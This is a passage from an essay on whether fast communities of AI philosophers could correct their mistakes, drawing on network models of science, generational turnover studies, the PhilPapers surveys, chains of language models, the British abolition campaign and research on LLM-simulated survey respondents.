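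### Where less communication stops helping

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers. In Zollman's version, the old treatment works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, and the simulated researchers know that the new one's rate is either 50.1 or 49.9. The difference is so small that 1,000 trials of the new treatment have about a 46 percent chance of making it look worse than the old one. It takes about 1.35 million trials for the new treatment to look better 99 percent of the time. If it worked 60 percent of the time and the other possible rate were 40, roughly 130 trials would be enough.

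Rosenstock and colleagues varied the new treatment's success rate from 50.1 to 70 percent, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the size of the community from 4 to 100. They found that sparse networks do noticeably better only when there are few researchers, few trials per round and nearly equal treatments. Otherwise, limiting communication just slows everyone down. They don't think anyone can use such models to tell real communities how to organize themselves. In their view, the models at most describe something that might happen, which is worth investigating mainly if it survives changes to the model or if there is reason to believe the model's conditions hold in the real world.

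Philosophy may seem to meet those conditions. Only a few people work on most of its questions, and the arguments on each side can look almost equally good. Adding a thousand AI philosophers wouldn't necessarily change this, because if they share most of their errors, they may count as only a handful of independent researchers, as the last section explained.

A software community could also get the benefit of slow communication without slowing down in calendar time. In the model, the number of rounds during which the researchers disagree protects the better treatment, and each round can be as short as the hardware allows. A designer can decide which copies read each other's work and let a sparse network run for ten thousand rounds overnight.

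But in every round of the model, researchers treat patients and observe whether the patients recover. Philosophers have no comparable way to test whether totalism is true.

### Talk without trials

Without the trials, arranging the four researchers in a ring would only delay their agreement. Suppose they are philosophers whose starting beliefs are about totalism, and in each round they average their own belief with those of the people they hear from. If everyone hears everyone, all four believe totalism to degree 0.4975 after one round. If they sit in a ring and hear only from their neighbors, their beliefs after one round are about 0.49, 0.44, 0.55 and 0.50. Each further round shrinks the remaining differences to a third of what they were, so their beliefs also approach 0.4975.

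Therefore, when everyone has the same number of neighbors, sparse communication does not change the final belief that averaging produces. It can change that belief when some people have more neighbors than others. In a wheel with ten members, the one in the center has about 22 percent of the influence on the final belief, and each of the others has less than 9 percent. AI systems that work in groups often have a coordinator whose summaries all the others read, so the coordinator's mistakes also have more influence than those of any other member.

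This overlooks that philosophers come up with new reasons as well as exchanging existing ones. A defender of critical-level views who keeps working on them may find a better version, which nobody would have looked for if everyone had abandoned those views a year earlier. In this respect, finding an argument is a little like running a trial, so Zollman's reason for preserving disagreement applies. A designer could keep several groups of AI philosophers apart while each develops its own position, then connect them later.

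The comparison fails because a search for arguments doesn't necessarily favor the truth. In the model, the better treatment heals more patients on average, so more trials eventually reveal it. A community that searches for arguments will find more of them for whatever view its members are good at defending. If AI philosophers have learned to defend totalism better than its rivals, ten thousand rounds will make totalism look stronger, whether or not it's true. The model's guarantee against keeping a bad idea also disappears, because there are no poor results to count against the idea.

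### Agreement for its own sake

People don't always act on their beliefs when the people around them act differently. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) analyzes a network model in which agents prefer, other things being equal, to do what their neighbors do. In some networks, the community can become permanently polarized in both beliefs and actions.

Suppose a researcher thinks a new treatment works 60 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, so she expects to do 0.1 better with the new one. If matching each of her two neighbors is worth 0.1 to her and both use the old treatment, she'll use the old one too. Her neighbors then get no results from her about the new treatment, even though she thinks it's better. Similarly, a member of a tightly knit group that uses the old treatment might learn from a friend outside the group that the new one is better but say nothing, so the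 others don't find out.

A philosopher who conforms in this way withholds her objections, which may be the only evidence her colleagues could have got from her. Slow communication can partly protect her, because she may finish a paper before she discovers that nobody agrees with it.

AI models have no careers to protect, but some conform anyway. In the debate experiments described earlier, copies of one model tended to go along with the majority, and small models persuaded each other to abandon correct answers in arithmetic. Better models might keep their correct answers, but it is less clear that they would keep an unpopular view about population ethics, where no calculation shows that the majority is wrong.

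Human conversations also stop when people go home, sleep, and talk to someone who wasn't there. A conclusion that seemed irresistible at night may look silly the next morning. A group of AI philosophers doesn't have to stop. At 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000), it gets through about eleven months of conversation while its human supervisor sleeps for eight hours, and its members may all agree by the time she wakes up.

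The designer can interrupt such a conversation by giving its conclusions to copies that took no part in it. She can also record what each participant believed before it began, which human philosophers rarely do. If nine out of ten rejected totalism at the start and all ten accept it at the end, she can't tell from the record whether they found a good argument or talked each other into a mistake, but she will know to investigate. She can then ask a fresh copy to read only the arguments, without learning who or how many accepted them, and see whether it changes its mind too.

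## Generational change

A human community gets fresh readers whenever its members retire or die and younger people take their posts. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation grows up" that is used to it, not because it convinces those opponents. If he was right, a community whose members never aged could keep its mistakes indefinitely. AI systems don't age, but a designer can replace every member of an AI community within seconds. Whether this would help depends on whether and how generational change corrects mistakes in human communities.

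### Did Darwin's opponents have to die?

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1868, his ally Thomas Henry Huxley congratulated him on living to see his ideas win. By 1880 practically every laboratory biologist and field naturalist accepted that species evolve. A naturalist who was 40 when the book came out was only 61 by then, so many of Darwin's opponents must have changed their minds.

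A weaker version of Planck's claim is that older scientists accept a revolutionary theory more slowly than younger ones. Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested this in 1978 on the reception of Darwin's theory, and others have tested it since. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin write in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that these tests have found little support for it. They suggest that scientists lose too much by resisting or ignoring a revolution. They expected established figures to have more influence over the ordinary research between revolutions, when no discovery is striking enough to settle an argument. Philosophers nearly always work without such discoveries.

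### After a star dies

To test this, Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. For each paper these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in their last five years, the researchers used an algorithm to collect articles on similar topics from a medical database, and they treated each collection as a subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and so 12 subfields. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields whose eminent scientist had died with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still alive.

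After a star's death, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Within five years the increase made up for the decline. The increase was concentrated in influential work. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more articles that ended up among the most cited 1 percent, but no more that ended up in the least cited quarter.

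Most of the new activity came from people who had worked in other fields, not from the star's rivals within the subfield. The newcomers wrote about the subfield's central topics, but the growth came from articles that cited none of its earlier work.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such an eminent person. The stars don't seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals. Fewer than 1 percent of the stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder. But fewer outsiders arrived when the star's surviving collaborators were in a position to limit access to funding or publication. An earlier version of the paper concludes that star scientists hold on to their position "a bit too long".

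These results support part of what Planck believed. They show that a star's death changes who publishes in a subfield and what they build on, but not that anyone accepted a truth the star had resisted. Citations measure influence, and a mistaken article can be influential. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are tiny. Philosophers mostly write alone, so a philosopher who dies leaves few coauthors to defend her work, though she may leave many students.

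### Eleven years of philosophers' opinions

In 2009, 931 philosophers at 99 departments answered the PhilPapers Survey, a set of 30 multiple-choice questions about their views. In 2020, 648 philosophers at comparable departments, about 27 percent of those asked, answered the same questions. PhilPeople, which publishes the results, compares the 2009 and 2020 answers for the departments as a whole and for the people who answered both times. If a view became more common in the departments but not among those people, the change probably came from turnover.

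The comparison uses a measure called "swing". When a question has two possible answers, the swing towards one is half the change in its lead over the other. For example, the share of philosophers in these departments who believe in a priori knowledge rose from 71.1 to 74.8 percent, and the share who don't fell from 18.4 to 13.6 percent. The lead grew from 52.7 to 61.2 points, a swing of about 4.3 points.

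| View | Swing in the departments | Swing among the same people |
|---|---|---|
| There is a priori knowledge | +4.3 | −1.5 |
| A moral judgment need not motivate the person who makes it | +4.4 | 0 |
| One ought not to divert the trolley | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Consequentialism | −0.5 | −4.0 |

Support for a priori knowledge rose in the departments but fell slightly among people who answered twice, so new entrants probably account for the change. The same seems true of the view about moral judgments. Views that gained more in the departments than among people who answered twice were often ones that younger philosophers favor. On the trolley problem, however, opinion shifted more among people who answered twice than in their departments. Consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong, lost four points among people who answered twice but hardly any in the departments.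 Consequentialist newcomers may have replaced those who changed their minds.

That last explanation is uncertain because the people who answered twice weren't typical. In 2009, 29 percent of them were consequentialists, compared with 24 percent in the departments. Swings can also be misleading. Non-classical logic, which rejects some standard logical laws, had one of the largest swings in the survey, 6.7 points in the departments, but the share of philosophers who accepted it rose only from 15.4 to 17.0 percent. The rest of the swing came from a fall in the share who chose classical logic alone, and the 2020 survey made it easier to choose both.

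Most swings among the same people were under 2 points. This is consistent with the common impression that philosophers seldom change their minds, but doesn't establish it, because a swing is a net figure. If a hundred philosophers gave up totalism and a hundred of its critics adopted it, the swing would be zero.

Even a philosopher who gives a new answer may not have changed her mind for good. *Nobody (really) changes* compares two models of how people answer repeated surveys. In the "active updating" model, changes persist. In the "settled dispositions" model, people drift back to their usual view. If an American says in one survey that abortion should be legal for any reason, and in the next that it shouldn't, either model could explain the change. Only a third survey can start to distinguish the models, and the PhilPapers comparison covers just two.

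The results suggest that opinion in philosophy shifts both because people change their minds and because new people arrive. They don't show whether any of the shifts was a correction. For example, belief in a priori knowledge could have grown because younger philosophers noticed a mistake, or because hiring committees came to prefer people who hold this belief.

### What a new generation brings

When one generation replaces another, gatekeepers leave, so nobody has to get past them or fear offending them. The newcomers have no published positions to defend, so a young philosopher can call the Repugnant Conclusion a decisive objection to totalism without disowning twenty years of her own work. They also bring attitudes that come from growing up in a different world rather than from their teachers' articles. A philosopher raised among vegetarians, for example, may find it odd that anyone needs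 an argument for caring about pigs.

Software can reproduce the removal of gatekeepers and newcomers' lack of commitments without waiting for a new generation. A different upbringing is much harder to copy because somebody has to live through different events, and a human childhood takes about twenty years at any value of k.

In the life sciences, the researchers who entered a subfield after a star scientist's death were not necessarily young, but they had trained elsewhere and drew on other research. The death may have removed what had deterred them from entering. If only the star's own students had taken over, the subfield would probably have continued in much the same direction.

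### March's organization

In 1991 the organization theorist James March published a model of how new members help an organization learn. Reality in the model is a list of facts, each with two possible values. Every member either has a belief about a given fact or has no opinion. The organization has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which a philosophy department might write down in a handbook. Members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code changes to reflect the beliefs of only those members who match reality better than it does.

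Suppose the handbook contains answers to five yes-or-no questions, and three are correct. The veterans have all adopted these answers, so theirs can't be used to improve the handbook. Now ten newcomers replace ten of the veterans and guess every answer. They get 2.5 right on average, so the members know less than before. But each newcomer has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four right, and there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. If that person's answers are copied into the handbook, it will have four or five correct answers instead of three.

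This only works if the newcomers don't learn the handbook too quickly. If the best of them adopts it on her first day, she gives up her better answers before anyone can copy them. March found that an organization ends up knowing more when some of its members are slow to learn its code. Moderate turnover helps when members learn quickly, because it brings back the disagreement that fast learning removes. When turnover is very high, nearly everyone is a beginner with little knowledge to add to the code.

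The model depends on the organization being able to tell whose beliefs are closer to reality. A company might do this by comparing its employees' sales. If the handbook's editors have no such information and copy a newcomer at random, they should expect to get 2.5 answers right, fewer than the three they started with. Following the majority of the newcomers doesn't help either, since the majority is guessing too. If the editors choose the newcomer who seems most sensible, they may well choose the one who already agrees with them.

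March's organization therefore needs results from outside, as Zollman's medical researchers do. Software may be able to supply them itself when the question is whether a conclusion follows from its premises, by checking the logic. Only computing power would then limit the speed of turnover, because March's model counts time in rounds and a system could run thousands of them overnight. No such results are available on whether totalism is true, so faster turnover would only change the mix of opinions sooner.

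### Replacing every member overnight

A designer can remove a gatekeeper from an AI community more easily than death removes one from a human community. If a coordinator's summaries influence the other agents too much, the designer can give its job to another agent and keep the old one available for questions. Nobody can ask Parfit, who died in 2017, how he would answer a new objection. When star life scientists died, their collaborators' output in the subfield fell by a fifth, a loss that a software community might avoid.

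The designer can also start new instances of the model with empty context windows, which supplies newcomers who have no positions to defend. But they all have the same weights, so each newcomer has much the same inclinations and training as the instance it replaces.

Southgate's philosophy website shows that turnover may do little to change a community's views. Its Claude models completed about thirty pieces of work a day in sessions that didn't share a memory, so the project has had more turnover than any philosophy department. But it still holds to dualism, because every new session works under the same commitments. A human department can also pass its commitments on to new members, but it can't require them to work under those commitments every day.

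Bringing in models from other companies is closer to what happened in the life sciences, although these models share many errors. The designer could also train new models on newer text, or only on text from before a certain date. But at k = 1,000, a model trained for each 30-year generation would have only 11 days of new human writing to learn from, along with 30 years' worth of writing by its predecessors. Nearly all of the new text would therefore come from the community the model was meant to refresh.

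### Fifty retellings

When each generation learns mainly from the last one's output, small habits can accumulate. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied this with chains of language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The first model in each chain received a text written by a person and produced a new one, which went to a fresh instance of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Combining these instructions with six models, 20 starting texts and five repetitions gave 1,800 chains.

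At each step, the researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. They wanted to know whether chains that started from different texts would converge on similar ones. To find out, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to the same value, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, with I = 0.4 and s = 0.2. The attractor is then 0.5. After one chain of 50 steps, a cheerful text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58 and a gloomy one that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.30, so the difference between them falls from 1.4 to 0.28.

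Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and measure. Their definition counts even a slight pull as an attractor, so the differences in strength are more informative than the presence of one. Convergence was strongest when models had to continue a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they only rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Some chains moved in opposite directions depending on the model. For example, texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o mini.

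The first step often didn't predict later results well. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. A designer who judges a model's philosophical habits from one essay could be similarly misled.

These models are small or old by today's standards, and the larger Llama model converged less strongly than the smaller one. The researchers also measured the style of the texts, not their opinions, so the study doesn't show that a chain of AI philosophers would drift towards a particular moral theory. But philosophy is closer to continuing a text than to rephrasing it. If opinions behave like toxicity, a chain that starts with a defense of totalism and one that starts with an attack on it could end with much the same view. An observer might mistake this for convergence on the truth,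 when it came from the model's own tendencies.

*Searching for Structure* (2024) had models pass an artificial language down six chains of eight generations each, on the reasoning that repeated learning can turn weak biases into strong effects. The first generation got random words for objects that varied in shape, color and number. Each later generation learned only part of the language and had to work out the rest. In one vocabulary from the paper, the words for two objects end in "pepi" and the words for three end in "pitite", which makes the language easier to learn. But one word, "ginupepi", covers two objects of a certain shape whether they are orange, blue or green.

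Philosophy students also learn from a selection of earlier work and have to reconstruct the rest. Totalism is easy to reconstruct, since a student who remembers that welfare adds up can work out most of it. Students are more likely to lose part of a critical-level view with a carefully argued threshold. After enough generations, a community of language models might hold whichever theories survive partial copying best. Even philosophers who count simplicity in a theory's favor wouldn't want a simple theory to win because its rivals had been copied badly.

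### When turnover loses the truth

A new generation can abandon true beliefs as easily as false ones. In the late nineteenth century, nearly all biologists accepted evolution, and those who had grown up with the idea were taking over from those who had fought about it. But the new generation gradually moved away from natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how evolution works, and toward other explanations. Biologists returned to natural selection in the twentieth century, with the help of evidence from genetics.

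Turnover can leave a community with fewer right answers even if newcomers are more likely to reject a false view than a true one. Suppose a community has answered 100 yes-or-no questions, 70 of them correctly, and each new generation reverses 10 percent of the right answers and 15 percent of the wrong ones. This counts as an error-correction mechanism, but because the community starts with many more right answers than wrong ones, the first new generation loses 7 right answers and gains only 4.5, which leaves 67.5.

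If this continues, the number of right answers settles at 60, whatever it was at the start. A community that began with 40 right answers would improve, and one that began with 70 would get worse. To improve on 70, newcomers would have to reverse wrong answers more than 7/3 times as often as right ones. The community that began with 70 would fall to about 61 after ten generations, which would take 300 years at human speed and less than four months at k = 1,000.

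Fast turnover is most useful to a community that is mostly wrong, and philosophers can't tell whether theirs is. Human communities partly protect themselves from losing correct views by changing slowly and keeping books. Biologists who returned to natural selection could still read Darwin. A software community can keep both complete records and the retired agents themselves. Before a new generation drops totalism, the designer could bring back the agents that used to defend it and have them answer the newcomers' objections. Their weights and notes would be unchanged since they retired, so they would defend totalism equally well whether it was true or false.

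## Public opinion and objections from the people affected

Philosophers mostly answer to each other. People outside philosophy tend to ignore them until somebody turns a philosopher's view into a rule that others have to follow. The people living under the rule may then report harms the philosopher didn't foresee, as the slaughterhouse workers did in the earlier example. They may refuse to follow the rule. They may also stop deferring to the experts and officials who defend it, who then have to justify a view they used to take for granted.

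People don't react any faster when an AI community runs faster. A community that didn't want to wait could use language models to predict their reactions, and researchers are already testing how well models can stand in for survey respondents. Whether this substitute is good enough depends on what real people's objections contribute.

### How Britain turned against slavery

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used the abolition of slavery to study how whole societies correct their moral beliefs. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarizes a lecture she gave in 2014 on the British case. She begins with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious, but as captain of a slave ship he bought, sold, tortured and killed people without scruple. He looked back on this with horror only later, when abolitionists had begun to challenge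 the slave trade seriously.

Many abolitionists argued from principles that slaveholders also claimed to accept, such as the Golden Rule. Anderson thinks these arguments settled very little, at least in the American debate, because the two sides disagreed about how the principles applied. Asking a slaveholder to imagine himself as a slave didn't work well either, since he could answer that slaves didn't want what he wanted.

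Even people who accepted the arguments against slavery often didn't want to end it immediately. In the Prindle Institute's podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who agreed that slavery violated people's rights but wanted to free most slaves only after decades, so that their owners wouldn't face sudden ruin. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because their rights were being violated. William Wilberforce led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, which abolished the trade in 1807. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, he wrote that year that slavery itself should continue for a while.

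Petitions brought many more people into the debate over the slave trade. The Sentience Institute, which studies social movements to help animal advocates, says the campaign's committee formed in 1787. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the trade spread within a few years, and how local antislavery groups across the country petitioned Parliament. People of different classes and churches also boycotted sugar grown by slaves. A conservative backlash against the French Revolution halted the movement for a time, but Parliament abolished slavery itself in 1833.

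When hundreds of thousands of people organize against slavery, Anderson counts that as very strong evidence that it isn't something "we can will together". She says that one or two people disliking it wouldn't show that it is wrong. The sugar boycott seems to be better evidence than the petitions, because a person can sign a petition to please a neighbor, but a family that gives up sugar for a year probably does object to slavery.

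Slaves knew more about slavery than anyone else. Anderson interprets every act of resistance as a slave declaring, "I don't accept this regime." In her interview examples, which are mostly American, slaves walked off plantations without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted their owner's pig. Haigh (2020) studies how the British public was affected by a major uprising that began in the British colony of Jamaica at Christmas 1831. The planters falsely accused Baptist missionaries of starting the revolt, and news of their persecution drew evangelical Christians into antislavery politics. As a result, many British voters and petitioners heard the slaves' objection partly as a story about mistreated clergymen, which had little to do with why the slaves had rebelled.

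### Why argument among the powerful had failed

At k = 1,000, an AI community could have deliberated for 46,000 years between the founding of the committee and the act of 1833. Anderson gives reasons to doubt that it would have reached the right answer without petitions or revolts.

American slaveholders argued at length that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North, because an owner wouldn't dismiss them when the price of cotton fell. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This is much better evidence than either side could have produced by argument. However fast a community reasoned, it would still have needed people to escape and others to report the escapes to get this evidence.

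Anderson also thinks that power biases moral judgment. People who can impose a rule on others have an interest in believing that the others accept it, and they can avoid hearing from anyone who says otherwise. Defenders of segregation in the American South, she says, would happily have let people sit at a table and talk forever. Her alternative is "contention", in which people complain about a rule, demand a different one, and disrupt ordinary life enough that those in charge can't carry on as before. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) draws the more general conclusion that societies are more likely to correct their moral biases when everyone affected can take part in testing new arrangements and interpreting the results.

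Software could have helped with part of this correction. Condorcet's writings treat women and slaves differently, and an AI critic that read all of them could have flagged the difference for him to explain. The speed of that step is limited mainly by computing power. But Condorcet might have had an answer ready, and a slaveholder could have ignored the critic's report.

The British case alone can't establish that contention is always necessary, and it has other explanations. Some economists think abolition succeeded because a growing part of the economy gave more power to people who had little to lose from abolition. If so, the petitions may have reflected how well those people could organize. This suggests that a movement with an equally good cause but less money might have failed, though their new power doesn't make their view less correct.

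The judgment that the nineteenth century learned something about slavery also risks being circular, because most people now make it using moral beliefs that the abolitionists helped to form. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how anyone could know that the change was learning without begging the question. In the interview she compares contention to a double-blind trial. Researchers trust a blinded trial more because blinding removes a known source of bias, and they can say this before they know the result. Similarly, a moral belief deserves more confidence if it survived objections from people whom the powerful would have preferred to ignore, though it may still be false. The comparison is imperfect because drug researchers have confirmed in other ways that blinding makes trials more accurate, and nobody has a comparable record of moral beliefs known to be true.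 Still, a slaveholder has an obvious motive to misjudge whether slaves are content, so he should ask them, and we can know this without a complete moral theory.

In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams makes a similar claim about later movements, including Black Lives Matter and #MeToo. She thinks these movements engage in moral inquiry that philosophers could learn from, and that activists do more than apply theories philosophers have already worked out.

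### Evidence and authorization

Suppose a community of AI philosophers advises a government to raise taxes for a century so that a much larger population can live well afterwards. Suppose they have also simulated the country's voters and correctly predicted that exactly 62 percent would accept the plan.

If most people would accept the tax, it probably doesn't impose a burden that they would find intolerable, so a prediction that they would accept it is useful evidence about the plan. If such predictions are always right, they are as informative as a vote. But nobody has agreed to pay the tax. If the government needs the voters' authorization, it has to get it from the voters, just as a candidate has to win the election before she takes office, even if a very good poll predicts that she will win.

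In an earlier version of this debate, John Rawls defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, so it can't bind anyone by itself. It may still bring out good reasons for the principles.

People sometimes act on predicted consent. A paramedic treats an unconscious stranger, who would presumably want it, because the stranger can't be asked and may die in the meantime. The government can ask voters about the tax, and a three-month referendum campaign would delay it by three months. That is an enormous delay by the standards of a fast system, but the speed of the machines doesn't make it any worse for the voters.

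Voters could also authorize a system in advance to settle certain questions without asking them each time. They might let it set bus timetables but not decide how many people there should be. The real voters would have to give this authorization themselves, because a simulated public can't delegate their authority.

Authorization by voters guarantees that people outside the system get a chance to object before anyone acts on its conclusions. It isn't strictly an error-correction mechanism, because voters can refuse a true view or authorize a false one, and a refusal is binding even when the view is true.

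### Norms that people build together

The distinction assumes that a plan can be right or wrong whether or not anyone accepts it. Some people who think about AI and society reject this assumption for social norms. In their view, people construct, rather than discover, what neighbors owe each other and what it is to live well together. They do this by reflecting, arguing and compromising. An AI system might correctly predict the norms that people would have agreed on after a century of discussion. If it imposed them, people would miss the process that would have made those norms their own, and they might feel like strangers in their own society.

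On this view, an agreement can still fail. People who construct norms are trying to live well together, and they may find that what they agreed on makes them miserable. The view is also compatible with relying on AI, since people could decide together to defer to it on some questions.

A moral realist will reply that accepting a norm doesn't make it true. Three hundred years ago, very few people who weren't enslaved thought slavery was wrong. If acceptance made norms correct, slavery would have been acceptable until abolitionists broke the agreement. Anderson has a good answer, because she includes the slaves among those whose acceptance matters. She holds that moral principles are those that everybody could will together, and the slaves' resistance showed that they didn't accept slavery even when nearly everyone else did.

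Her answer works less well for those who can't take part. A pig can struggle but can't agree to a principle. The trillions of people in Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion don't exist, so nobody can ask them whether a life barely worth living is better than none. Living people could appoint representatives for them, but the representatives would need to know what possible people are owed, and totalists and their critics disagree about that.

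In practice the two sides can agree on a good deal. A realist can accept that morality leaves many arrangements open and that people have to choose among these together, and can also think it wrong to force even a true moral theory on people who reject it. The two sides differ most over how much of a public debate a perfect prediction could replace. It could in principle do everything the debate does for a realist who only wants to know which norms are best, but not for someone who thinks that people construct their norms.

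### Survey respondents made of software

Actual predictions are far from perfect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues described a basic method in *Out of One, Many* (2023), using GPT-3, which is now obsolete. They wrote a short "backstory" for each of a set of real respondents to an American election survey, based on that person's characteristics, and the model read it before answering a question in the person's place. Later researchers have trained models on past survey answers, or built an imitation of each individual from that person's interviews and questionnaires.

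Suppose 60 percent of a country lives in cities and 40 percent in the countryside. The model gives city people a 70 percent chance of supporting a new rule, and country people a 40 percent chance. Predicted support is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 58 percent. If the model instead gives each simulated person the most likely answer for their group, every city person supports the rule and every country person opposes it. Total support is then 60 percent, which might be close enough for a pollster, but someone looking for objections would miss the 30 percent of city people who object.

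Early results were encouraging. A review table in *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) rates the work of Argyle and colleagues as positive, along with a study whose simulated voters matched real voting patterns. It rates GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's results on climate change opinions as mixed. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reviews later work, including a 2025 study that compared models' answers to opinion polls with people's. In that study, Boelaert and colleagues found that the models were systematically biased and their answers varied too little. The errors also changed from topic to topic, so a correction that worked for one topic might fail for the next. Boelaert and colleagues called this combination "machine bias".

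*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is a stricter test, because the researchers registered their plan in advance and made predictions for an upcoming survey. They gave the simulated respondents the answers from a 2025 survey of residents and used them to predict answers to questions that appeared only in the 2026 survey. On most questions, the simulated answers differed detectably from the real ones on a standard statistical test. The test detected no difference on two questions for a model without special training, on one for a model trained on survey data, and on none for another model trained on survey data.

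The simulation also overstated how much residents knew. The untrained model predicted that 4 percent of residents would know nothing about one of the survey's topics, but 56 percent of real residents knew nothing about it. Language models draw on text about almost everything, and they tend to give a substantive answer where a person would say they don't know. A simulated public would probably answer questions about totalism like people who had taken a philosophy course.

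The simulations were better at predicting which groups would differ, and in which direction, than at predicting the size of the difference. A fast philosophical community could use this. If simulated farm workers dislike a new slaughterhouse rule more than simulated office workers do, the designer has a reason to ask real farm workers first.

### Opinions that nobody has formed yet

The real residents' answers to repeated questions hardly changed from year to year, so old data didn't cause the models' mistakes. That stability also made the survey a fairly easy case, since the models had recent answers from the same population, but they still made large errors. Opinion can shift much faster, as it did when abolitionists changed what a large part of Britain thought within a few years.

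*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) calls the gap between when a model was trained and when researchers use it "temporal displacement". The gap may hardly matter for basic emotional responses, but it seriously limits what a model can reveal about political opinions and social attitudes, which can change fast. Researchers can test whether simulated opinion keeps up by copying the design in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compares simulated answers with surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025, including years after a model's training data ends. A model that has only memorized old surveys should do worse in the later years, and one that ignores the date should give much the same answers for every year.

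*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) concludes that even the best models don't yet simulate people faithfully enough to transform research with opinion surveys or behavioral experiments. It describes tasks that follow the same people over time as "unsolved". One such task is to predict how the lives of at-risk children will turn out.

Language models have trouble simulating opinion change even when nothing new happens outside the conversation. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), software agents started with opinions between −2 (strongly opposed) and 2 (strongly supportive), then discussed topics such as civil rights. Their opinions drifted towards neutral whichever language model, social network or recommendation system the researchers used. The researchers compared the agents with an older mathematical model,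 in which each person's opinion is a mixture of their starting view and the current views of those they hear from. It predicted a large shift on civil rights among the political right, which the agents didn't reproduce. The comparison included no real people, so the mathematical model could be the one that was wrong. But if simulated publics generally drift towards neutral, they would be bad at predicting a movement like abolition, in which people who had barely thought about slavery came to hate it.

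*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested simulated opinion using data from America in One Room, a project in which Americans discuss policy together and answer surveys about it. It found systematic biases and warned that they could mislead policymakers.

Better models will probably reduce some of these errors, and agents built from long interviews may do so sooner. There is plenty of data for predicting what people think now, since many of them have already written down their opinions. Predicting what they will think after a new experience is harder, because nobody in the records has had it. A model can still draw on similar cases. It may predict the complaints about a 3 percent rise in a city's property tax quite well, because many other cities have done the same. It may be less accurate if the city lets AI systems run its schools according to a new theory of welfare, because even the most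 similar cases may be quite different.

Anderson has a related doubt about philosophers' thought experiments, which she calls "simulated deliberation". People often regret important decisions once they have lived with the results, even when they thought hard and had all the information they could get. She argues that if serious deliberation fails in this way, deliberation about cases nobody expects to face should fail more often. A simulated public has a similar weakness, since its members don't have to live with the results either.

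The British campaign against the slave trade would be a good test, but the training data of today's models includes its outcome. A designer could train a model only on texts from before 1787 and ask it whether the public was about to turn against the trade. Most Britons then thought nobody could change the trade, and very few of the texts would be by slaves. The model might describe British opinion in 1787 accurately but miss the slaves' objection, which mattered most.

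### When the public is wrong

Real people can also be a poor source of correction. Before the abolition campaign, British public opinion helped to protect the slave trade, and the backlash after the French Revolution protected it again. In the United States in the 1830s, mobs attacked abolitionists, and the legal scholar Richards argues that state and national repression of their speech kept the South, and for a long time the whole country, from discussing slavery reasonably in public. The University of Bath summary of Anderson's lecture notes that social movements can be reactionary. People can also stop deferring to experts who are right, as many do with doctors who recommend vaccines.

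Public objections correct errors only if people object more often to bad policies than to good ones. Suppose half of all new policies are harmful. If people protest against 80 percent of the harmful policies, but also against 60 percent of the harmless ones because those policies are unfamiliar, a protest raises the probability that a policy is harmful only from 50 to 57 percent. If the protesters have lived under the policy for a year, they may object to 80 percent of the harmful policies and only 10 percent of the harmless ones. A protest then raises the probability to 89 percent. A protest simulated by a model is likely to be closer to the first case, since the model can easily reproduce people's dislike of unfamiliar policies and has no experience of the policy.

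Listening to the people affected doesn't settle whom to believe, because they may disagree. Abolition affected planters as well as slaves, and the planters objected loudly and could truthfully say that it would cost them money. Anderson would give more weight to objections from people who have less power and had no part in making the rules. This seems right about slavery, but a fast philosophical community would need to apply it to thousands of disputes in which it is harder to tell who has power. The community might also judge each objection by the theory under dispute. For example, totalists could record every complaint, calculate that other people gained more than the complainants lost, and conclude that nobody had pointed out a mistake.

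## Real-world consequences of acting on a philosophical view

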